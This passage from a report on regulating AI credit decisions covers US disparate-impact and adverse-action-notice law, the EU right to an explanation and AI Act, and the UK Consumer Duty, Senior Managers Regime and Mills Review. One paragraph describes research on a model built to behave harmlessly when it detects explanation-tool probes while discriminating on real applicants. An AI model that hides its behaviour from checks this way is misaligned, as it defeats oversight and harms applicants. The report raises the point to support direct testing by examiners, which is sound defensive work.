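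Borrowers can still bring their own disparate impact claims under the Act, and courts no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of an unclear statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether judges will agree with the CFPB. But the Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender that stopped looking for less discriminatory models in July 2026 would therefore probably owe nothing under the Act for the period before a ruling against the CFPB.

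Mortgages are different. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims, and an agency cannot repeal that decision.

State law also remains. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by FBT Gibbons, describes the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting as federal enforcement shrank. Massachusetts reached that settlement without an AI statute, relying on its general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and therefore state law too, a claim that would be harder to bring against a lender doing the same today. The attorney general also called the failure to guard against unequal results unfair in itself, which doesn't depend on the federal regulation. New York's own ban on credit discrimination covers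 some characteristics that the federal Act does not name, such as military status. The 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

### The four tests

Lenders that use software to make credit decisions are still subject to these laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including decisions about loan terms, so a platform such as Upstart cannot easily leave all the responsibility to the banks that use its model.

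Whether an unequal result is illegal now depends on the type of loan and the state. A mortgage lender that ignores a less discriminatory alternative may still be breaking federal law, while a credit card lender that does the same is complying with the CFPB's regulation. Before July 2026 both risked liability, although neither could have known how much accuracy it had to give up to comply.

Discrimination by a model should be easier to prove than discrimination by loan officers, since an examiner can rerun every application through the model. New York did something close to this with nearly 400,000 applications. But outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so testers must estimate it from details such as names and addresses. Applicants see only their own results, and advocacy groups learned the size of Upstart's racial gap because the company gave a monitor access.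 A lender that no longer fears a disparate-impact claim has less reason to run such tests or keep the results.

The sanctions for discrimination were light. Goldman Sachs paid nothing over the complaints about women's credit limits, and Upstart faced no penalty. For other failings in the Apple Card business, the CFPB later ordered Apple to pay $25 million, and Goldman Sachs to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*. Earnest's settlement was small, at $2.5 million, but the company must report to the attorney general every year for three years after its first compliance review and hand over its underlying data on request.

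## Explaining a credit refusal in the United States and the European Union

American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since 1977, so applicants whom Upstart or Earnest turned down were entitled to know why. The European Union imposed a similar duty through data protection law, and in 2024 it added a law specifically for AI. If a lender uses a learned model to refuse a 34-year-old nurse a loan of 10,000 dollars or euros, what she can find out about the decision depends on whether she lives in the United States or the European Union.

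### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited only discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020), in the United States Code, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. The lender can send its reasons with the refusal, or tell the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. Either way, the reasons must be specific.

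The Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) illustrates the purpose of the duty. In 1980 Terry Fischl asked to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. The lender's credit supervisor thought his credit history was too short and found no record of him making payments as large as the loan would require. The refusal letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". The court held that the letter broke the law, even though this wording closely resembled a phrase on the regulator's sample form, because Fischl could not tell from it what was wrong. The credit report behind the decision wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as a past one, and with only the letter to go on, he had no chance to correct it.

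The court relied on the Senate's 1976 report, which gave the duty two purposes. Lenders who have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct a mistake.

A person made the decision about Fischl, but the duty also applies when software decides. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose the real factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment. It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The nurse's notice might therefore list only "card balances, length of employment, length of credit history".

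### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular (Federal Register, 2022) about models too complex for their owners to explain. It concluded that a lender may not use such a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. A footnote added that tools for explaining a model's decision afterwards only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

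A second circular, issued in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2024), warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the sample form. If a lender's model rejects someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a sufficient explanation. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, it would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop. In an earlier case, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2008 that the lender CompuCredit had cut limits partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

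On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents and explained how lawyers could still use them in court. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB argued generally that guidance should reduce the compliance burden and that an agency cutting back enforcement has no pressing need for it. It did not criticise the reasoning of either circular. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still included both circulars in June 2026.

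Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a new circular from May 2026 with the same message. The description matches the 2022 circular so closely that the column may be referring to that circular with the wrong date.

The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and the CFPB had stated in both circulars that they imposed no legal requirements. Cooley lists three changes that the CFPB made to the regulation in July 2026, and none concerns notices. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended that month, still includes its section on notifications. An American lender must therefore still give the nurse accurate reasons, and she can sue if it doesn't. But the CFPB no longer tells lenders to check the tools that produce those reasons.

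The borrower's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to tell her if it relied on information from outside sources. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused over her rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. The article also reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending.

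### How two methods find different reasons

A traditional scorecard assigns points for each factor, so the lender can see where an applicant fell short. The CFPB's commentary allows the lender to measure this by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who barely passed or all applicants.

The two comparisons can produce different main reasons for a refusal. Suppose the nurse scores 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. Applicants who just passed score an average of 32 for credit history and 36 for income, so her largest shortfall is in credit history, at 12 points. The averages for all applicants are 34 and 50, so compared with them her largest shortfall is in income, at 20 points. The lender may give either as the main reason.

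A learned model turns the whole application into one number. It might not assign points to each factor, and the effect of one input can depend on the others. Lenders therefore use attribution methods, which run the model on altered versions of the application and divide the result among the inputs.

Suppose the model gives a typical approved applicant a 4% risk of default. High card balances add 1 percentage point and a recent change of job adds 5. A short credit history adds nothing by itself, but combined with high balances it adds 6. The nurse has all three, so her predicted risk is 16%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%.

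One method resets each input in turn to its typical value, leaves the others unchanged, and records how far the risk falls. Another uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory that the popular tool SHAP applies to models. It starts with the typical applicant, switches the inputs to the nurse's values one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. High balances add 1 point if they are switched before the short history and 7 if they are switched after it, for an average of 4.

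| Input | Fall in risk when reset | Risk after reset | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 7 points | 9% | 4 points |
| Short credit history | 6 points | 10% | 3 points |
| Recent change of job | 5 points | 11% | 5 points |

The reset method ranks card balances as the main reason for the refusal, while the Shapley method ranks the nurse's change of job first. Both calculations are correct. But lower card balances would have got her the loan, while staying in her old job would not have changed the decision. A notice could list all three inputs here. If the model used 300 inputs and the notice listed four, the choice of method could decide whether card balances appeared.

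### Tests of the explanation tools

In *Machine Learning Explainability and Fairness* (2022), the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested explainability tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on credit models. In one test, they checked whether changing the inputs a tool had picked out moved the model's prediction more than changing random inputs. Some tools identified the important inputs reliably and others did not, and no tool was best at every regulatory task. These results support the 2022 circular's footnote, since they show that a lender can check its tool and has good reason to.

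Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that widely used explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, as in the nurse's case. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to settle such conflicts. A lender could choose the method that produced the least embarrassing reasons without the applicant knowing.

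A dishonest lender could also build a model that hides its discrimination from explanation tools. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, describes a model that discriminated by race on realistic cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an artificial one, so the tools reported harmless reasons. Nobody has shown a lender doing this, but because it is possible, an examiner should test the model directly as well as read the tool's report.

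*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can be no better than guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. Defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it worked better. In the nurse's case, the question would be what the lender would have decided if her balances had been lower.

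*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Blattner, Scott Nelson and Spiess, considers what a regulator should demand when it can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They argue that allowing only simple, transparent models is wasteful if complex ones predict much better and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. They also argue that explanations of a model's average behaviour are generally a poor basis for regulation, and that tools aimed at a particular problem, such as racial disparities, do better. Their tests on consumer lending data supported this. The argument concerns supervision, not letters to applicants, but like the example, it suggests that the right explanation depends on what someone needs to do with it.

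### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved". As late as 2024, *Regulating AI in Financial Services* (Mirishli, 2024) described a right to explanation as one that commentators had inferred from the regulation.

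SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall only on the lender, which does not have the details.

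Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling left open how much an applicant could learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the Court, an Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment. She needed further proceedings to find out what the firm had to provide.

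The Court held that the firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had shown her did not match the refusal, and the Court required the firm to explain the result it had actually used. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs secrecy against the right of access. An Austrian provision restricting access on grounds of secrecy was incompatible with EU law, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

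SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations of automated credit decisions* reports that the Court also suggested telling the applicant how much different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the nurse, for example, "With average card balances, we would have approved you." The Court called this one appropriate method and did not require it, but this answer is the more useful of the two in the example.

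| | United States, federal law | European Union, GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals covered | All, including a loan officer's | Automated ones, including those that depend heavily on a score |
| When she learns the reasons | With the refusal, or on request | On request |
| Content | The principal reasons, usually up to four | How the firm used her data to reach the result |
| What the lender may leave out | How or why each factor counted | Trade secrets, if a regulator or court agrees |

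The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, fills part of the gap in the second column. If a consumer lender uses any automated processing in assessing the nurse, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and have a person review the decision.

### What the AI Act adds for credit scoring

The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Its main requirements apply before a lender refuses anybody:

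- The developer must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, looking for foreseeable harm to people's rights and testing the measures meant to reduce it.
- Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must look for bias, and under strict conditions may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find it.
- The system must log events automatically, and the lender must normally keep the logs for at least six months.
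- People who understand the system's limits must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it.

The developer must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It certifies its own compliance without outside inspection. Many lenders must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act also gives the nurse a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

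These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, more than six years after the European Commission proposed the Act. They will not apply to a system already in service by then unless its design later changes significantly, which gives lenders some incentive to launch early and avoid major changes.

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, published a comparison of the Act with existing banking and payments law. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though banks would have to do some work to fit the two sets of rules together. Its 2020 lending guidelines already covered the quality and explainability of automated credit models. The Act also lets banks meet some of its requirements through their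 existing governance rules. It will therefore probably have the most effect on credit agencies and lenders that banking supervisors don't oversee.

### Whether the specific law is worth its cost

The older duties concern what a lender tells an applicant after a refusal. The AI Act adds requirements to test the model on people like her and to log what it does, and the resulting records could also help enforce the older duties. If the nurse suspects that her job was not the real reason, an examiner could check using a log of her application and good documentation of the model. The Act also places duties on the company that built the system, whereas the American notice duty falls on the lender.

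It does much less to improve the explanation itself. None of its requirements settles whether the nurse was refused mainly because of her card balances or her change of job. The Court's 2025 ruling, which is based on a law that never mentions AI, comes closer.

The Act's reliance on a definition of AI also has a drawback. The definition excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so a hand-built scorecard could refuse the nurse for the same bad reason and fall outside the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines left it debatable whether the definition covers simple statistical methods, including the logistic regression that many lenders use. Lawyers will spend time on that boundary, which has little to do with how badly an applicant can be treated. The GDPR avoids the problem by covering automated decisions of every type.

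Colorado has chosen a narrower AI-specific law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show a refused customer all the data the AI used and let her correct it. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A list of 300 inputs would not show the nurse which of them mattered, but it would let her spot an error like the one in Fischl's credit report. Together with the federal notice, the list could serve her better than either would alone, and it costs lenders far less than the AI Act's documentation.

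### The four tests

The American duty to explain a refusal binds the lender but not a company that only sells it a score, although other law requires some disclosure about credit scores. Since the SCHUFA ruling, European law can apply directly to such a company. A European lender may try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal, but this works only if the employee actually exercises judgment.

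A lender breaks American law if it gives a vague or false reason for refusing credit, or no reason at all, even if the refusal was justified. This makes the duty to explain a refusal one of the more definite duties in finance. But a lender with several defensible reasons can comply by choosing one that doesn't help the applicant. In the European Union, a lender now clearly breaches the law if it sends an unreadable formula or withholds everything as a trade secret, but the Court of Justice left the required level of detail to be settled case by case.

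Fischl could prove his case from the refusal letter alone. The nurse would find a precise but wrong reason much harder to detect, because she would need to run the lender's model herself. Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months but doesn't mention keeping a copy of the model. The logs and documentation required by the AI Act would help, but the Act doesn't require lenders to save every version of the model.

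An American applicant can recover her actual losses, including damages for distress, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 if the lender was reckless. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so a lender that sends a million misleading notices risks at most 50 cents a notice in punitive damages. European regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover under the GDPR, and up to €15 million or 3% under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Those maximums are large enough to change conduct, but the woman who was refused a €10 phone contract had to go to court more than once to get an explanation.

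## The United Kingdom's 2026 inquiries into its existing rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the European Union, but it has no equivalent of the AI Act. For financial firms it relies mostly on two general regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for their part of a firm. In 2026 a committee of MPs and a review for the FCA examined whether such rules are adequate for AI. The committee accused the authorities of exposing consumers to serious harm. The review found the framework sound, and neither recommended a separate AI rulebook.

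### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. The FCA looks at the results in four areas: the design of products and services, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support. Firms must collect data on how their customers fare, and their boards must review it at least once a year.

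The Consumer Duty goes further than the American duties in the robo-adviser cases, which were mainly about disclosure. An honest description would not be enough, because the firm would also have to show that the service was fair value. A firm also cannot excuse a foreseeable bad result by pointing out that nobody understands its model.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good outcome. Suppose a customer lets her bank's AI agent move £20,000 among the bank's savings accounts, and she earns £720 in a year. Her old account would have paid £200, and the bank's best account would have paid £820. She earned £520 more than if she had done nothing, but £100 less than she could have. The bank and the customer would choose different comparisons, and the Duty does not specify which is right.

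Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them and can order compensation.

### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each firm divides responsibility for its business among senior managers, whom regulators must approve, and records each manager's share in a Statement of Responsibilities.

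If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but only if she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that failure. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but moved it to the regulator in 2016.

The best guide to what this means for software is a case against the bank TSB that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform built and run by Sabis, a company in the same group. The platform failed, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

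A manager who relied on an AI supplier's assurances in the same way would be in a similar position. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) describes the FCA's view that AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when the firm has outsourced the system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that widespread use of AI could engage several managers' duties, and that a manager is unlikely to avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleague in charge of IT.

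It is much less clear how much a manager has to do. Suppose a bank's lending model treats weekly wages as monthly and wrongly refuses 900 people before anybody notices. The FCA would ask the head of lending whether anyone had tested the model on weekly-paid applicants, who reviewed the refusals and how quickly she could have switched the model off. She might answer that other banks don't run that test either. A standard based on what a reasonable manager would do gives managers little guidance while they are still working out what is reasonable.

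### The policy of writing no AI rules

The FCA has kept the same policy through several rounds of questions. Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises* quotes the FCA's description of itself as a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator". BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA told MPs the same in oral evidence, and named the Consumer Duty, the senior managers rules and its operational resilience rules as the frameworks it would use. Lawyers therefore expected any enforcement over AI to be for breaches of existing obligations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025).

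Firms mostly like this policy but complain that they can't tell what it requires. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the FCA that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on how the two regimes apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies supply part of the service. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* also records that some members wanted non-binding examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. Davidson's (2026) *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* reports that legal experts were also urging the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

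### The Treasury Committee's charge

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened its inquiry *AI in financial services* on 3 February 2025. The Committee heard from regulators and industry, and in September it wrote to AI providers with questions. On 20 October an outage at Amazon's cloud service disrupted several British banks. The Committee's chair wrote to the Treasury the same day to ask why it had not yet brought companies like Amazon under financial regulators' supervision.

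In its report of 20 January 2026, the Committee concluded that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It was worried about opaque credit and insurance decisions, fraud, misleading financial advice from chatbots, and products so closely tailored that disadvantaged customers would lose access to them. It was also worried that many firms depended on a few American technology companies.

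The Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need to fulfil their responsibilities. It also asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock. It wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which lets regulators oversee the services those companies sell to financial firms. The Treasury had held this power for more than a year without using it.

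"Wait and see" was a harsh description of the FCA, which was already running programmes to help firms test AI, but a fair one of the Treasury's record on critical third parties, where the law existed and nobody had applied it. The Committee's case was about exposure to harm rather than harm already done, so it could not show that the existing rules had failed customers. Its complaint about senior managers did not need evidence of past harm, because firms themselves were asking what the rules meant.

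The Bank of England answered in a letter dated 16 March, and the Committee published the collected responses on 16 April. The FCA promised further guidance but did not move towards AI-specific rules. In June its head of cross-cutting policy, Alex Smith, confirmed that this guidance would consist of examples of good and poor practice, according to FOW (2026), a derivatives industry news service.

### The Mills Review

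The FCA had started its own inquiry in January. It asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to consider how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He drew on 140 written submissions for his report, which appeared in July.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) arranges uses of AI on a five-level spectrum adapted from academic work on AI agents. Each level is named after the person's role. An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise the terms of a savings account. A collaborator works with it to compare accounts. A consultant gives guidance while AI draws up a plan for switching accounts. An approver signs off a transfer that AI has prepared. An observer lets AI make transfers within agreed limits and checks the log afterwards.

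Mills expects firms to move along this spectrum but doubts that many services will become fully autonomous. By 2026, more than half of respondents to industry surveys were already piloting or deploying AI agents, though mostly for limited tasks under human oversight. Agents had been almost absent from such surveys two years earlier.

His overall verdict was that the framework "remains sound". For each regime, he then rated how well it would work at each level.

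| Person's role | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty | Operational resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Effective, because people directly oversee the work | Effective, because firms can measure outcomes by established methods | Increasingly complex, because many firms depend on a few providers |
| Collaborator | Effective, because accountability stays clear | Effective, for the same reason | Increasingly complex, though firms can still identify most dependencies |
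| Consultant | Effective, but people may need to challenge the AI's output | Effective, but personalised offers raise questions about fair value | Increasingly complex, because shared models may make firms err together |
| Approver | Increasingly complex, because AI-run processes are harder to oversee | Increasingly complex, because consent and understanding are harder to show | Pressure point, because one failure may hit several firms at once |
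| Observer | Pressure point, because meaningful human control is hard to show | Pressure point, because decisions never stop and one-off consent may not be enough | Possible system-level failure, because problems may spread too fast for a coordinated response |

The operational resilience rules come under strain earliest. They require each firm to identify its important services, decide how long customers could tolerate losing them, and test whether it could recover in time. A bank can do all this properly and still fail at the same time as other banks that rent the same model. How much the AI does on its own hardly matters to this risk, so the strain begins at the operator level. Mills also points out that firms with similar models might all withdraw credit from the same kind of customer, and that regulators can't easily see how many firms share a supplier.

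If an agent makes thousands of small decisions for a customer, the firm will struggle to show under the Consumer Duty that she understood them, and she may lose money before she knows anything is wrong. Mills fears that, under the Senior Managers Regime, the regulator may be unable to identify who was really responsible, or the responsible manager may have had no real control. He thinks clearer guidance on reasonable steps would help, as would better tools for checking models before and during use. Future models may also be less opaque.

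### How far to trust the verdict

The finding that the framework is sound rests largely on what firms and other interested parties told the review. Mills reports that respondents did not ask for changes to the system and that no firm wanted a different model of accountability. This shows that the regimes are acceptable to the people they govern, but not whether they protect customers. Mills is frank about the strains, but he was partly judging his own work, since he writes that he was proud to help build the approach behind the Consumer Duty.

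The ratings are reasoned forecasts not based on enforcement cases, and some older cases fit them badly. In 2012, Knight Capital's router acted within preset instructions while staff monitored it, which puts it at the observer level, a high level of autonomy. Betterment's tax-loss software was at the same level. Both ran on fixed formulas, and once regulators investigated, they could reconstruct in detail what had gone wrong, so high autonomy did not make the failures hard to prove.

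If an employee approves every refusal by a learned credit model, the model sits at the approver level, or lower if the employee really decides. But if she has 300 refusals to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each and probably can't tell when the model has misread somebody's wages. Mills acknowledges that oversight weakens when reviewers are overworked, have too little information or trust the model too readily. Yet in his table he rates the Senior Managers Regime as effective at the three lower levels, where an opaque model can already cause this problem.

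He also describes the consultant level in two ways. Either AI recommends and the person decides, or AI leads and the person gives guidance. Accountability is much clearer if the person decides, so the rating at that level depends on which version a firm adopts. A table that also rated how well a firm can reconstruct a decision would have predicted the hard cases better than one based on autonomy alone.

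After the review, A&O Shearman wrote in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that it expected both regimes to stay unchanged, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. It also noted that the FCA would review its regulatory perimeter, which Mills thought general-purpose chatbots were straining. By October the FCA was incorporating six of his seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

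### The October examples

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published its examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its contacts with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, which includes a scheme for testing AI in live markets. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The law firm advised its clients to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

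The FCA met the Committee's deadline more than two months early. Three days later, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that despite the risks, the FCA would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

The FCA's policy is not to take enforcement action against conduct that it considers in line with its guidance or supporting materials, so a manager whose situation closely matches an example of good practice has some protection. She has much less protection if her situation is new, as situations involving AI often will be.

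David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), he connected this to a gap in senior managers' accountability. His clients pay for certainty, and no regulator could list every reasonable step for technology that changes every few months. But the FCA could answer part of the Committee's narrower question, what level of assurance a manager needs, without predicting the technology. For instance, it could state whether a manager may rely on a supplier's own tests or must have someone independent repeat them. The PRA's case against Abarca suggests the answer for outsourced platforms, but managers should not have to infer it from a fine.

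The FCA returned to the subject in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use AI agents in finance. Few people had doubted that responsibility for agents stays with the business and its senior managers, but the FCA reminded firms of this, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

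### What supervisors found inside firms

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed nearly 120 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), the edition Mills still cited in July 2026. Three-quarters were already using AI, and another tenth planned to within three years. About 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But most named three or more accountable people or bodies, which fits poorly with a regime meant to give each responsibility a clear owner.

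Only 34% of the firms claimed to understand the AI they used completely, and 46% reported a partial understanding, largely because they had bought models from other companies. About a third of all uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. The firms reported these figures themselves and had reason to overstate their understanding. Senior managers at firms that only partly understand their systems may have trouble showing that they controlled them.

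Australian financial firms are also under general duties that don't mention AI. *Beware the Gap* (2024), a report by the securities regulator ASIC, looked more closely at a smaller group of 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. Together they had 624 uses of AI in operation or development in December 2023. Well over half were less than two years old or not yet live, and 61% of the firms planned to expand their use of AI within a year.

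Only 12 of the 23 firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as accessibility, and only 10 had policies on telling customers about AI. One firm relied on a supplier's credit-scoring model without being able to see which variables affected an applicant's score. ASIC found a risk that firms' governance would fall further behind their use of AI as they adopted more complex systems. It said it would keep monitoring firms and take enforcement action where necessary.

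A missing policy is not in itself a violation, and a firm with no written fairness policy may still treat its customers fairly. The British and Australian figures also predate most AI agents. But they are the most direct evidence available on how general duties work before a regulator brings a case, and they suggest that many firms had not turned those duties into procedures.

### Whether silence means compliance

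The FCA has yet to announce a penalty over a learned model or AI agent that harmed retail customers. This could mean firms are complying. In the British survey, firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low importance to the business, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Software that drafts internal memos, for example, is unlikely to harm a customer. Supervisors also settle many problems privately, as American examiners do with deficiency letters.

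But enforcement is slow. Regulators penalised Robinhood about a year and a half after the conduct ended, Citigroup after two years, Betterment after about four and Citadel Securities after seven. A model that began to mistreat customers in 2024 would probably not have led to a published penalty by now. Suppose an observer initially thinks serious violations are as likely to be common as rare, and the chance of seeing no case by now is 90% if they are common and 99% if they are rare. Seeing no case should then raise her confidence that they are rare only from 50% to 52%.

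The Consumer Duty is meant to reduce this problem by making firms look for harm themselves. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms do this. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), the FCA lets smaller firms track a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm.

An average can hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide what to offer 40,000 customers who are behind on their loans. Before the bank used the model, 95% of them reached an affordable arrangement. Under the model, the figure stays at 95% for 38,000 customers but falls to 60% for the 2,000 who have a mental illness. Another 700 people now go without an affordable arrangement, but the overall rate falls only to about 93%. If the bank investigates only when that rate drops below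 90%, it won't investigate. Under the Duty, firms should compare groups of customers, but the bank can do that only if it knows who belongs to each group, and many people never tell their bank about an illness.

A regulator could find such a problem by, for example, sending a bank's chatbot 1,000 invented customers, half of whom mention depression, and comparing the offers. The FCA plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes, and Mills wants it to build AI tools that monitor firms continuously and spot patterns that no single firm can see. Such testing and monitoring would be a much better basis for judging the framework than the number of fines, but they need timely, detailed data that many firms may not yet produce.

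Enforcement may also be about to increase. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings of action over failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. That number may not be a count of violations, since the FCA published examples and announced no penalties. But if even a tenth of those firms had broken a rule, the earlier silence would have been poor evidence of compliance.

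### The four tests

Both regimes bind every firm they cover, whether it built its AI or bought it, but they do not bind the supplier. Regulators have power over a supplier only if the Treasury designates it as a critical third party, and that power covers only the resilience of its services.

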